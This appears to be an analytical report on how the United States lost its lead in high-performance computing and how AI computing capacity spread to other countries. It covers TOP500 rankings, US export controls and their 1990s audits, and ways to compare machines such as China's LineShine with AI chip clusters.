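# The Loss of US Dominance in High-Performance Computing and the Global Spread of AI Computing Power

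## How the United States led in supercomputing and how the lead narrowed

High-performance computing (HPC) uses many linked processors to solve problems too large for ordinary computers. The United States led the field for most of its history, and its military and intelligence planners came to assume that rivals lacked comparable machines. This was a planning assumption, a statement about an adversary that planners treat as true until evidence changes it. With the rise of artificial intelligence (AI), the assumption is now that a given foreign actor lacks AI resources comparable to American ones.

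For a long time, about half of the world's 500 fastest computers were in the United States, and American companies designed most of the processors in the rest. Until 2010, the only other country to reach first place in the world ranking was Japan, an ally. The US government could also block sales abroad. Export officials measured computer speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), recalled in a 2015 newspaper article that the agency "still wanted an MTOPS advantage" over target countries. But the companies behind the American lead needed foreign customers. *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (The Register, 2015) reported that Hayden had argued for looser limits while in office because strict ones were hurting the American computer industry, on which the NSA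 itself relied.

### What the machines are and how people measure them

A supercomputer is a group of computers, called nodes, that work together on one problem over a fast network. To model the air around a wing, an engineer divides the space into small cells and gives each node a block of them. The nodes exchange results at the borders of their blocks after every step. Summit, an American supercomputer from 2018, has 4,356 nodes, each with two general-purpose processors and six Nvidia graphics processors. Graphics processors do many simple calculations at once, which also suits AI. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models.

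A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. A supercomputer's speed is the number of FLOPs it performs per second, written FLOP/s. A teraflop/s is a trillion FLOP/s, a petaflop/s is a thousand teraflop/s, and an exaflop/s is a thousand petaflop/s. A machine that passes one exaflop/s is called "exascale".

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Scientific simulation usually needs 64, because small rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. For AI, 16 or fewer are usually enough. Processors can handle shorter numbers faster, so a machine's speed depends on the precision used. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, scored 415.5 petaflop/s in a 64-bit test, while TOP500 (2020) put its peak at over 1,000 petaflop/s at the lower precisions common in AI. A valid comparison of two countries' computers therefore requires figures at the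 same precision.

AI computing consists of training and inference. Training builds a model from data. The chips run examples through the model, measure its errors and adjust its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. Training the largest models occupies many thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model. A single request needs few chips, but serving millions of users needs many. Those who lack the chips to train a leading model may therefore still be able to run one.

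### The top of the list since 1993

The best-known record of the American lead is the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers. It began in 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim and has appeared every June and November since. It ranks machines by their performance on Linpack (HPL), a 64-bit benchmark that times how long a computer takes to solve a very large set of linear equations. Owners run the test themselves and decide whether to submit the result.

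The first TOP500 leader, the CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, performed 59.7 billion operations per second. American and Japanese machines then alternated in first place until 1997, when ASCI Red, which the US Department of Energy funded for defence work, became the first to pass one teraflop/s. In its history of the list, TOP500 credits the programme behind ASCI Red with laying the foundation for US dominance. The Earth Simulator in Yokohama interrupted that dominance in 2002. It was almost five times as fast as the previous leader and stayed first for five lists. The table shows each later change of leading country, plus Sunway TaihuLight, which replaced another Chinese machine in first place.

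| First place from | Machine | Country | Linpack speed on taking first place | Main processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | Earth Simulator | Japan | 35.9 teraflop/s | Japanese |
| November 2004 | BlueGene/L | United States | 70.7 teraflop/s | American (IBM) |
| November 2010 | Tianhe-1A | China | 2.57 petaflop/s | American (Intel, Nvidia) |
| June 2011 | K computer | Japan | 8.16 petaflop/s | Japanese (Fujitsu) |
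| June 2012 | Sequoia | United States | 16.3 petaflop/s | American (IBM) |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | China | 33.9 petaflop/s | American (Intel) |
| June 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight | China | 93 petaflop/s | Chinese (ShenWei) |
| June 2018 | Summit | United States | 122.3 petaflop/s | American (IBM, Nvidia) |
| June 2020 | Fugaku | Japan | 415.5 petaflop/s | Japanese (Fujitsu) |
| June 2022 | Frontier | United States | over 1 exaflop/s | American (AMD) |
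| June 2026 | LineShine | China | 2.198 exaflop/s | Chinese (LX2) |

China held first place on ten TOP500 lists in a row, from June 2013 to November 2017. The United States regained first place with Summit and later built three exascale machines, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, all in Department of Energy laboratories. El Capitan led the list from November 2024. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) records Germany's JUPITER Booster as the first exascale system on the list outside the United States. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) then announced that LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, had taken first place on its first appearance. It still held first place in November 2026.

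### Why so many countries could build one

Early supercomputers relied on special processors that few firms could make. From the 1990s, builders increasingly used clusters of commodity chips, the same kinds that went into office servers and consumer electronics. Roadrunner, the first machine to exceed one petaflop/s on Linpack, used an advanced version of the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3. Sales of laptops, phones and games now funded much of the development that weapons laboratories once had to pay for.

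In a 2012 net assessment of foreign HPC, US intelligence analysts remarked on "the ease with which any country, firm, or research facility" could set up an HPC centre. The hardware was for sale and much of the software was free. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, released the assessment in 2023.

The lead narrowed most clearly against China, which had 28 systems on the TOP500 list in 2006 and none in the top 30. By June 2016 China had 167 systems to the United States' 165, and it also led in total performance. The reporter Michael Feldman gave those counts on the TOP500's own site in *China Races Ahead in TOP500 Supercomputer List, Ending US Supremacy* (2016), but he noted that many Chinese entries belonged to internet providers and anonymous firms that had run Linpack on clusters bought for other work. American firms did the same, so the counts overstate scientific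 computing in both countries by an unknown amount.

Supercomputer builders who bought parts still depended on their suppliers. Intel processors ran 455 of the 500 systems on that 2016 list, and the US government had already tried to use this dependence as leverage.

### The refusal of Intel chips in 2015

Tianhe-2's owners planned to roughly double its speed with newer Intel accelerators, the add-on processors that do most of the arithmetic. In August 2014 the US Department of Commerce told Intel that it needed an export licence to ship them. Intel applied, and the department refused. In February 2015 the department added China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which built the Tianhe machines, and three national supercomputing centres to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters may not supply without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and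 Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explains that officials believed Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, both built with American processors, were used for "nuclear explosive activities".

Five months later, Lu Yutong, the Tianhe designer, told a conference in Germany that a Chinese accelerator would replace Intel's. The Next Platform, in *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips*, inferred from the short schedule that NUDT must already have been working on it. The upgrade was originally due by the end of 2015, but Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, reported that it was still under way in September 2017. The new accelerator, the Matrix-2000, could perform about 2.5 teraflop/s, compared with 1.0 for the Intel accelerator it replaced. The machine kept its Intel host processors.

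China's processor industry predated the US embargo. TaihuLight, which took first place in June 2016 with a 260-core Chinese processor, had a predecessor from 2011 that already ran on a Chinese chip of the same family. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, thought the embargo probably had no effect on TaihuLight's timetable, though it did prompt a more concerted effort to make such chips in China. On this evidence, the embargo delayed one other machine by about two years and added urgency to a programme that was already well along.

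The United States kept adding Chinese supercomputing organisations to its Entity List. In 2019 it added Sugon and a computing institute in Wuxi, which together with NUDT led China's exascale work, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) then listed more national supercomputing centres, including the one in Shenzhen. That centre now houses LineShine, and Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) names Lu Yutong as the machine's chief designer.

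The episode is an imperfect guide to AI chips. US officials reported that TaihuLight's processor was made with a 28-nanometre process, which was already old in 2016. The best AI chips need much newer factories.

### Three official assessments and a forecast

US government bodies reviewed the country's lead three times in eleven years, and each time described it in weaker terms. The 2012 net assessment drew on two months of work by an interagency group and a three-day meeting of officials and industry. It concluded that "the United States is the world leader in high performance computing", citing the country's fast machines, its stock of application programs, which was the largest and most varied, and a workforce able to use them. But US investment was flat or falling while other countries' was rising, and a significant part of the workforce would retire within a decade. Among countries well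 behind, which the drafters called outliers, they expected fast followers, "often with a narrow military and defense focus". Such a country can matter to military planners even if it ranks far from the top.

TaihuLight prompted the next review. About 60 people, 40 of them from government agencies, met in September 2016 and concluded that China had reached "near-peer status", according to the NSA-DOE report *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016). They were impressed by how the machine was used. Earlier top-ranked Chinese machines had done little of note except run benchmarks, but teams using TaihuLight supplied three of the six finalists for that year's Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific work on supercomputers. China had never had a finalist before. At 93 petaflop/s, TaihuLight was also more powerful than all the systems then available to the Department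 of Energy (DOE) combined.

The participants tied this directly to defence, because designers of nuclear weapons, aircraft, ships and missile defences all depend on simulation. They warned that if China fielded a weapon designed on superior computers, the United States might over- or underestimate what the weapon could do. They thought the United States was "extremely likely" to lose its lead if nothing changed, and many suggested that China would be ahead as early as 2020.

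In *The DOE and NSA Construct Doomsday Scenario for American HPC*, Feldman (2017) was unconvinced by the alarm. He pointed out that TaihuLight was short of memory, which handicapped it in many applications, and predicted that three American machines under construction would outrun it within 9 to 18 months. Summit passed it fifteen months later. Feldman also wondered whether the alarm was partly a way to win funding. That suspicion is fair, because the meeting called for a surge of public investment and many of those present worked for the laboratories and vendors that would receive it.

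On the TOP500 list of June 2020, the year of the forecast, China led only in the number of systems, as it already had in 2016. Japan's Fugaku was first, and TOP500 (2020) placed the American machines Summit and Sierra second and third, ahead of China's TaihuLight. China had 226 systems to 114 for the United States, but the American machines were faster on average and had more computing power in total, 644 petaflop/s against 565, according to figures carried by Inter Press Service. The forecast was conditional, though, and its condition was not met, because the United States went on to spend heavily on exascale machines.

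The published record is also incomplete. *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* (Data Center Dynamics) relays a report that Chinese operators provisionally entered two machines for a 2019 list, at about 260 and 315 petaflop/s, and withdrew them before publication. Both would have ranked above Summit. If the report is right and neither machine replaced one already listed, they would have raised China's total for June 2020 to roughly 1,140 petaflop/s, well above the American figure, though Fugaku would still have been the fastest single machine.

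In 2021, a year before Frontier, an anonymous source said that China had exascale machines, according to Data Center Dynamics's *China may already have two exascale supercomputers*. Jack Dongarra, who introduced the Linpack benchmark and helps run the Top500 list, later said that no results for the machines had arrived and that their performance "remains a mystery", as the South China Morning Post reported in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. The meeting's forecast looks wrong judging by the list, but it may have been close to right if unlisted machines are counted.

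In *America's lead in advanced computing is almost gone*, published in the Georgetown Public Policy Review, Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Chad Evans and Daniel Armbrust tried to measure the gap in several ways. China had overtaken the United States in number of listed systems and had equalled or passed it in Gordon Bell Prizes over the latest five years, but the United States kept a slight lead in total computing power. The three authors also used a late 2019 survey with detailed answers from 40 of the largest American computing users. Of these users, 42% believed that Chinese competitors had outpaced them in computing, and 79% believed that the Chinese were improving faster.

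The survey is the weakest of these measures. It covered only forty organisations, and few of them can have known Chinese facilities well. The Council on Competitiveness, where Evans is an executive, ran it jointly with MIT, and the Council exists to argue for this kind of investment. The figures for total computing power are better evidence, although they leave out some machines, and they point to near parity by the start of the 2020s.

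In 2023 a subcommittee of ASCAC, the Department of Energy's advisory committee on scientific computing, chaired by Dongarra, went further and told the department that the United States "is no longer the unambiguous leader". Its members wrote that Japan, the European Union and China had all fielded systems on a par with the fastest American ones. This overstated the position of Japan and Europe, because Japan's Fugaku ran at less than half of Frontier's speed and Europe had no exascale machine on the list until 2025.

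The evidence for China was indirect. Chinese researchers were publishing results that only an exascale machine could have produced, without describing the machine, so the members concluded that China had "at least matched" American capabilities. LineShine has since made that conclusion easier to accept. The stronger claim that China might deploy ten exascale machines by 2025 remains unconfirmed. LineShine was the only large new Chinese system on either of the 2026 lists (TOP500, 2026), but Chinese national laboratories still keep most of their machines off the lists.

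### The largest machines move to private companies

While governments watched one another's laboratories, the largest concentrations of computing were forming in commercial data centres. The ASCAC subcommittee described an industry dominated by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the United States and Alibaba and Tencent in China. By 2023 their data centres were already far larger than scientific ones in floor space, electricity use and number of servers. Their market value was about ten times that of their component suppliers, so the suppliers designed for their needs, with more low-precision arithmetic for AI and less attention to the 64-bit arithmetic that weapons designers and climate scientists need.

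Little of this shows up in the TOP500, because companies have no need to run Linpack on data centres they built to train and serve AI models. Microsoft did submit one cloud system, Eagle, which uses Nvidia H100 chips and ranked seventh in 2026. The Next Platform (2025) warned that the list does not cover the whole market. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and its top ten was unchanged.

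LineShine belongs to the older tradition because a government centre bought it and it has no dedicated AI accelerators. The experts Reuters consulted for *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought its first-place ranking might reveal more about Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than about China's standing in AI.

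## Stating the assumption so that it can be tested

The sentence "foreign actors lack comparable AI resources" is too vague to check. Two analysts could agree on every fact about China's computers and still disagree about whether it is true, so better data alone would not settle whether China lacks AI resources comparable to American ones. LineShine's first place in the TOP500 does not settle this either, because the list measures a different kind of computing.

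### A claim with five parts

Anyone who wants to check the sentence first has to name an actor, a task, an amount of computing, a length of access and a date. Suppose a planner's draft reads "Country A lacks AI computing comparable to ours". A testable version would be:

> As of 1 December 2026, the armed forces of Country A and their contractors cannot obtain the use of 20,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days in a row, at home or abroad, to train a new language model.

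An H100-equivalent is a unit of AI computing capacity. A chip's capacity in H100-equivalents is its peak 8-bit operations per second divided by those of an Nvidia H100. The country and numbers here are invented.

| Part | In the example | Why the claim needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The armed forces of Country A and their contractors | A country's internet companies may own chips that its army cannot use |
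| Task | Training a new language model | Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one |
| Amount | 20,000 H100-equivalents | "Comparable" could mean a tenth of American capacity or all of it |
| Length of access | 90 days in a row | An actor that borrows a cluster for a weekend cannot finish a long training run |
| Date | 1 December 2026 | New factories, purchases or rules can change the answer within months |

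The total computation available to an actor depends on both how many chips it can use and how long it can use them. Twenty thousand chips running for 90 days supply 1.8 million chip-days. An actor with only 2,000 chips could in principle do the same computation in 900 days, or about two and a half years. Whether the delay matters depends on the task.

The longer statement would be false if analysts confirmed that Country A's army had a cluster of that size to itself for three months. No finding could refute the vague version, because its defender can always reply that the resources are not really comparable.

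### The three premises of 1995

American export officials faced a similar problem with supercomputers in the 1990s. They had to decide how fast a computer could be before a company needed a licence to sell it to Russia or China, which meant deciding what those countries lacked and could not easily get. The Departments of Commerce and Defense commissioned a study from Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, gave them a method that others could repeat as well as a set of numbers. They argued that controls on computers rest on three premises:

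1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers. Without them, people cannot solve the problems, or can solve them only badly.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on these problems.
3. The computers have features that allow governments to control who gets them.

Controls have no purpose if either of the first two premises fails. For example, a computer fast enough to design an advanced fighter aircraft is of little use to a country whose factories cannot build one. If the third premise fails, controls have no effect. That premise also depends on the countries having no other source, such as an industry of their own.

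According to the Stanford study, all three premises held during the Cold War. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) gives the practical reasons for the third. Until the mid-to-late 1980s, supercomputers were large, manufacturers built few of them, and buyers depended on the manufacturer's help long after the sale, so a government could hardly acquire one in secret and keep it running.

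### Two lines and the space between them

The study measured computers in MTOPS, the unit that export officials already used. Engineers calculate MTOPS from a machine's hardware, mainly from how fast its processors carry out operations and the length of the numbers they handle. Because this doesn't involve running a test program, the result is a theoretical peak and may be a poor guide to how well the machine does a particular job.

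The authors then set two thresholds. The lower one is the limit of control, the performance below which officials cannot realistically keep a computer from a determined buyer. It depends on how small the machine is, how many units the makers sell, whether they sell through resellers, how cheap the entry-level model is and how easily an owner can upgrade it without help. The authors compared the resulting figure with the performance of the best computers that Russia, China and India had, and used the higher of the two as the limit. In mid-1995 they put it at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

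The upper line is the performance that important applications need. To find it, researchers asked practitioners for the smallest computer configuration that would do the job, then looked up its MTOPS rating. The minimum often depends on how soon the result is needed. A codebreaker who needs a key within 24 hours gains little from a machine that takes a week. For a problem of fixed size, the minimum falls over the years as programmers find better methods. One group of applications, including work on acoustic sensors and radar imaging, started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, started at about 10,000.

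A licensing threshold makes sense only between the limit of control and the performance that important applications need. A lower threshold burdens exporters without stopping anyone, and a higher one lets foreign buyers legally get a machine that is good enough for those applications. If the limit of control rises past what every important application needs, no sensible threshold is left. There was still some room in 1995. Goodman and colleagues judged that a threshold of 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS would give up very few applications that were not already lost, and would stay enforceable through 1996.

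A planner can use the same two lines to test a claim that some country lacks the computers for a task. If the task needed 1,000 MTOPS, the claim was already unsafe in 1995. If it needed 7,000 MTOPS, the claim was plausible in 1995 but, on the study's forecast, unsafe by 1997. If it needed 10,000 MTOPS, the claim would have become unsafe some time before 2000. The answer depends on the task and the year, so it can change even if nothing changes in the country itself. Many such claims would have failed immediately, because a large number of the roughly 600 American military research and testing applications plotted in the study needed less than 1,000 MTOPS.

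Even for computers powerful enough that export controls can work, the claim needs evidence, because those controls sometimes fail. After the US government relaxed its rules in 1996, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and paid an $8.5 million fine.

### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The US government raised its threshold nearly a thousandfold in about a decade. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces most of the changes. The figures below from 1996 onward are for countries such as China and Russia.

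| Change | Performance above which exporters needed a licence, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 |

Politics shaped some of these numbers. In 1993 the US government wanted to raise the limit from 195 to 2,000 in one step, but it coordinated its supercomputer controls with Japan, which would accept only 1,500. The civilian limit of 1996 matched the study's first group of applications. The military limit of 2,000 was less than half the level described as controllable in the study. Officials later said they had wanted to be conservative, but they had no record of how they chose the number.

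The Bureau of Industry and Security defended a later increase by arguing that widely available computers had overtaken the 1995 levels. The trend was real. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. An ordinary office computer could by then reach a speed that the United States had tried to keep from the Chinese army in 1996. The limit of control therefore did pass 7,000 MTOPS, but the desktop figures do not show that this happened as early as 1997.

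### The auditors' objections and the reply

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, examined the 1996 decision in *Export Controls* (1998). GAO found two faults in the Stanford study, the source officials had cited most.

The study called a computer uncontrollable when tracking it would cost more than government and industry were willing to bear, but it never estimated that cost. Its other criteria were also loose. For example, it said tracking became difficult once manufacturers had sold somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. GAO found that American companies' subsidiaries dominated sales abroad and that Japan and Germany had similar controls. Officials believed that China's own machines reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000. GAO concluded that countries like these could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign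 suppliers without restrictions.

The second fault was that *Building on the Basics* reviews the US government's own applications, although the government had asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with such computers. The second premise therefore went largely untested.

GAO's witnesses relayed the authors' reply at a Senate hearing in September 1998 (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). The authors maintained that they had enough information for their theoretical approach. They were less sure of their definition of "uncontrollable" and admitted that they had not fully applied it to the range of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. As for the countries of concern, Goodman said that the US government did not systematically collect the necessary data.

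William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, argued at the same hearing that GAO had asked the wrong question. He said it hardly mattered whether foreign firms made fast computers, because buyers could find American ones all over Europe and Asia, including second-hand. He testified that manufacturers had sold thousands of machines between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, and hundreds above that.

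These sales figures fit the study's estimate fairly well and are the kind of evidence GAO had found missing. But Reinsch presented them almost three years after the decision they were meant to support, and he was defending his own department's policy.

GAO's second objection is the more serious one for a planner. A Department of Energy study finished in June 1998 shows that the usefulness of fast computers to a nuclear weapons programme depends heavily on the country. It concluded that they would help China's programme most, especially under a ban on testing. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS than before, because they had just collected data from their own nuclear tests. A new nuclear state would probably build a simple weapon, for which a personal computer was enough.

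In a second Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that export controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They found it increasingly hard to identify an application that was extremely important, that countries of concern were likely to pursue, and that depended on computers governments could still control. They also concluded that neither they nor the US government knew enough to judge which countries could use the machines productively.

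### Clusters of ordinary computers

All these thresholds applied to single machines, but a buyer could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster. The 1995 study gave this little attention. In 1998 a GAO specialist told the Senate that experts disagreed about how mature the technology was, because the slowest part of a cluster holds back the rest.

Two years later, GAO's auditors were much more critical, calling the system ineffective in *Export Controls* (2000). Builders had assembled clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while the licensing threshold for a single computer was 28,000. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that people in many countries, including China and India, knew how to build them. Running them was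 harder because, without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

The government kept its limits on single machines but continued to raise them. To justify the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, the president's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and listed ten companies as producers. GAO contacted all ten and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only one, Unisys, was making such a server by May. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply, because the industry had already made its case informally.

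The State Department accepted that the justification had shortcomings but thought the conclusion was right, because countries could cluster smaller computers anyway. But the Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance computer. GAO added that countries of concern had struggled to build computers of this class themselves.

Both departments could be right, because whether a country with clusters had "comparable" computers depended on what it wanted to compute. Goodman and colleagues estimated in 1995 that clusters or networks of uncontrollable computers could handle, at least adequately, about two-thirds of the weapons research and development programmes they examined. Clusters could not handle work in which the processors had to exchange large amounts of data almost instantly, and they did not fit into an aircraft.

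### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

US controls on AI chips date from October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Bureau argued that controlling these chips was critical to preventing or limiting the development of weapons of mass destruction and advanced weapons systems, a justification that closely follows the first of the three premises. The analogy with the 1990s is weaker for the third premise, on whether control can work.

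Clustering still works, and it is now the normal way to train a large model. In the 1990s the government restricted finished computers while their processors were sold openly, so a buyer could legally buy the parts for a faster one. The current rules restrict the processors themselves, but a buyer can still build a cluster from weaker, uncontrolled chips. Ten thousand chips that are half as fast have the same combined peak speed as 5,000 leading ones, but they may need more electricity, and they spend more of their time exchanging data.

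The leading chips also come from fewer sources. Reinsch said in 1998 that factories around the world could make the processors of the day. A handful of companies now design the best AI chips, with Nvidia well ahead of the others, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. Governments can apply controls to these few companies, an option they did not have with desktop processors.

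The comparison is less favourable to control further down the supply chain. AI chips are small, manufacturers sell them in the millions, and many reach their users through server makers and resellers. By the Stanford criteria, these features suggest that officials will struggle to track the chips. A smuggler may well get a thousand past them, but getting a hundred thousand through is much harder. The limit of control for AI is therefore better expressed as the number of chips an actor could collect than as the speed of one machine.

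For China, this number has to include domestic production. An analyst using the 1995 method compared what a country could get despite the controls with what it already had from other sources, and took the higher figure. Domestic machines rarely affected the result because they were so much slower. But China now makes its own AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C. Taking only the higher figure would undercount, because an actor can use imported and domestic chips at the same time, even if it cannot easily combine them in one training run.

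Large clusters are easier to detect than the single computers of the 1990s, some of which could stand unnoticed in an office. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the 20,000 in the example would need around 14 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. That requires a large building and power supply, which analysts can look for in satellite images and electricity contracts. They have much less to look for if the actor only wants to run a finished model on a few hundred chips. Even a thorough search of Country A's territory would miss any chips that its army rents in another country.

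## Choosing a measure of computing power

Whether China or the United States leads in computing power depends on the measure. China has the world's fastest computer, LineShine in Shenzhen, according to the TOP500, which ranks machines by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic. But the United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI chips, 72% of the capacity supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI mostly counts chips by their 8-bit speed. Both measures are sound, but they suit different tasks, so an analyst should use the one that fits the task a claim is about.

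### What Linpack, HPCG and HPL-MxP measure

Linpack measures how fast a computer solves a set of linear equations in which every unknown can appear in every equation. Solving *n* such equations takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the running time. LineShine solved 37,647,359 equations, or about 3.6 × 10²² operations. At 2.198 exaflop/s, this took four and a half hours. Processors spend little of a Linpack run waiting for data, so a good machine gets close to its theoretical peak. LineShine reached 80% of its peak, according to TOP500.

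The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) also solves equations, but they resemble those in simulations where each cell affects only its neighbours, so most of the coefficients are zero. The processor does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), LineShine is first with 22.00 petaflop/s, only 1% of its Linpack score. Japan's Fugaku is third with 16.00 petaflop/s, although its Linpack speed is a fifth of LineShine's.

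HPL-MxP tests mixed-precision computing, which uses short numbers for most of a calculation and long ones where accuracy requires them. As *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) explains, the computer first solves a set of equations roughly, doing most of the work at 16 bits or a similar low precision. It then corrects the answer in 64-bit steps until the answer is as accurate as Linpack requires. The score is Linpack's operation count divided by the total time, including the corrections. The score is therefore a rate of equivalent work, and it makes no sense to add it to Linpack exaflops or compare the two. HPL-MxP doesn't train an AI model, but it uses the kind of arithmetic that AI chips do best.

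The table gives the June 2026 results for the four fastest machines on Linpack.

| Machine | Country | Linpack, exaflop/s | HPCG, petaflop/s | HPL-MxP, exaflop/s | HPL-MxP divided by Linpack | Power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 22.00 | 7.92 | 3.6 | 42.2 |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 17.41 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 29.7 |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 14.05 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 24.6 |
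| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 5.61 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 38.7 |

LineShine ranks first on both 64-bit tests but fourth on HPL-MxP, at less than half of El Capitan's speed, because it has no separate AI chips. Its designers instead built matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, into the general-purpose processors. Sun Yat-sen University presents this as an advantage, because the machine does not have to move data between a processor and an accelerator. But the design limits the gain from using shorter numbers. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives a peak of 2.7 exaflop/s at 64 bits and 11 exaflop/s at 16 bits, only four times as much. A speed-up of 3.6 was therefore close to the most that LineShine could achieve.

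### LineShine in H100s

Few commercial data centres have a Linpack score, so comparing LineShine with one requires another common unit, here the equivalent number of H100 chips. Dongarra reports that LineShine's HPL-MxP run used 16-bit arithmetic, so its result of 7.92 exaflop/s should be divided by the 16-bit speed of an H100. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the combined 16-bit peak of 200,000 H100s and closely related H200s at 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or one petaflop/s per chip. LineShine's result therefore matches the combined peak of about 8,000 H100s.

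This comparison is a little unfair to LineShine, because it uses LineShine's measured performance but the H100's theoretical peak, which H100s do not reach in practice. Comparing theoretical peaks for both gives LineShine a higher figure, and the figure is higher still at 8-bit precision.

| Basis | LineShine | One H100 (peak) | LineShine in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL-MxP result, 16-bit | 7.92 exaflop/s | 1 petaflop/s | about 8,000 |
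| Peak, 16-bit | 11 exaflop/s | 1 petaflop/s | about 11,000 |
| Peak, 8-bit | 40.2 quintillion operations per second | 2 quadrillion operations per second | about 20,000 |

The H100-equivalent is an 8-bit unit, so the 8-bit figure is the official one. It makes LineShine look more powerful relative to an H100 than a 16-bit figure would, because LineShine's 8-bit speed is nearly four times its 16-bit speed, while an H100's is only twice. LineShine's 8-bit mode also handles only whole numbers, which suit inference better than training. In the invented claim about Country A, the limit was 20,000 H100-equivalents for training a language model. A machine like LineShine would just reach that limit at 8 bits but fall well short of it at 16 bits, which its owners would be more likely to use for training.

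A large AI data centre has far more computing power than LineShine on any of these measures. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, holds chips equivalent to 1,112,000 H100s. Nvidia's chips are about half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so the count in H100s is roughly the same at either precision. The site's capacity is thus about 140 times LineShine's HPL-MxP result, 100 times its 16-bit peak and 55 times its 8-bit peak. Comparing electricity instead would understate the gap, because the site can supply its computers with 946 megawatts, only 22 times what LineShine drew during its Linpack run.

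LineShine is still useful for AI. Research teams used it for 14 submissions to the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes. Several of these used AI, and six of the 14 became finalists. One team combined AI with physical simulation to screen ten trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours. Such work needs 64-bit speed as well as AI arithmetic. An actor could be far behind in training language models and still have one of the world's best machines for AI-assisted science, including weapons science.

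### What the TOP500 leaves out

Owners choose whether to enter their machines in the TOP500. In June 2020 China had 226 systems on the list. In November 2026 it had 18, the seventh-highest number, and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China's count fell because old machines dropped off as the entry threshold rose and Chinese owners mostly stopped submitting new ones, not because Chinese computing shrank by nine-tenths. Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they did not have permission to submit, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*. By his account, China had capable machines but wanted to avoid American attention.

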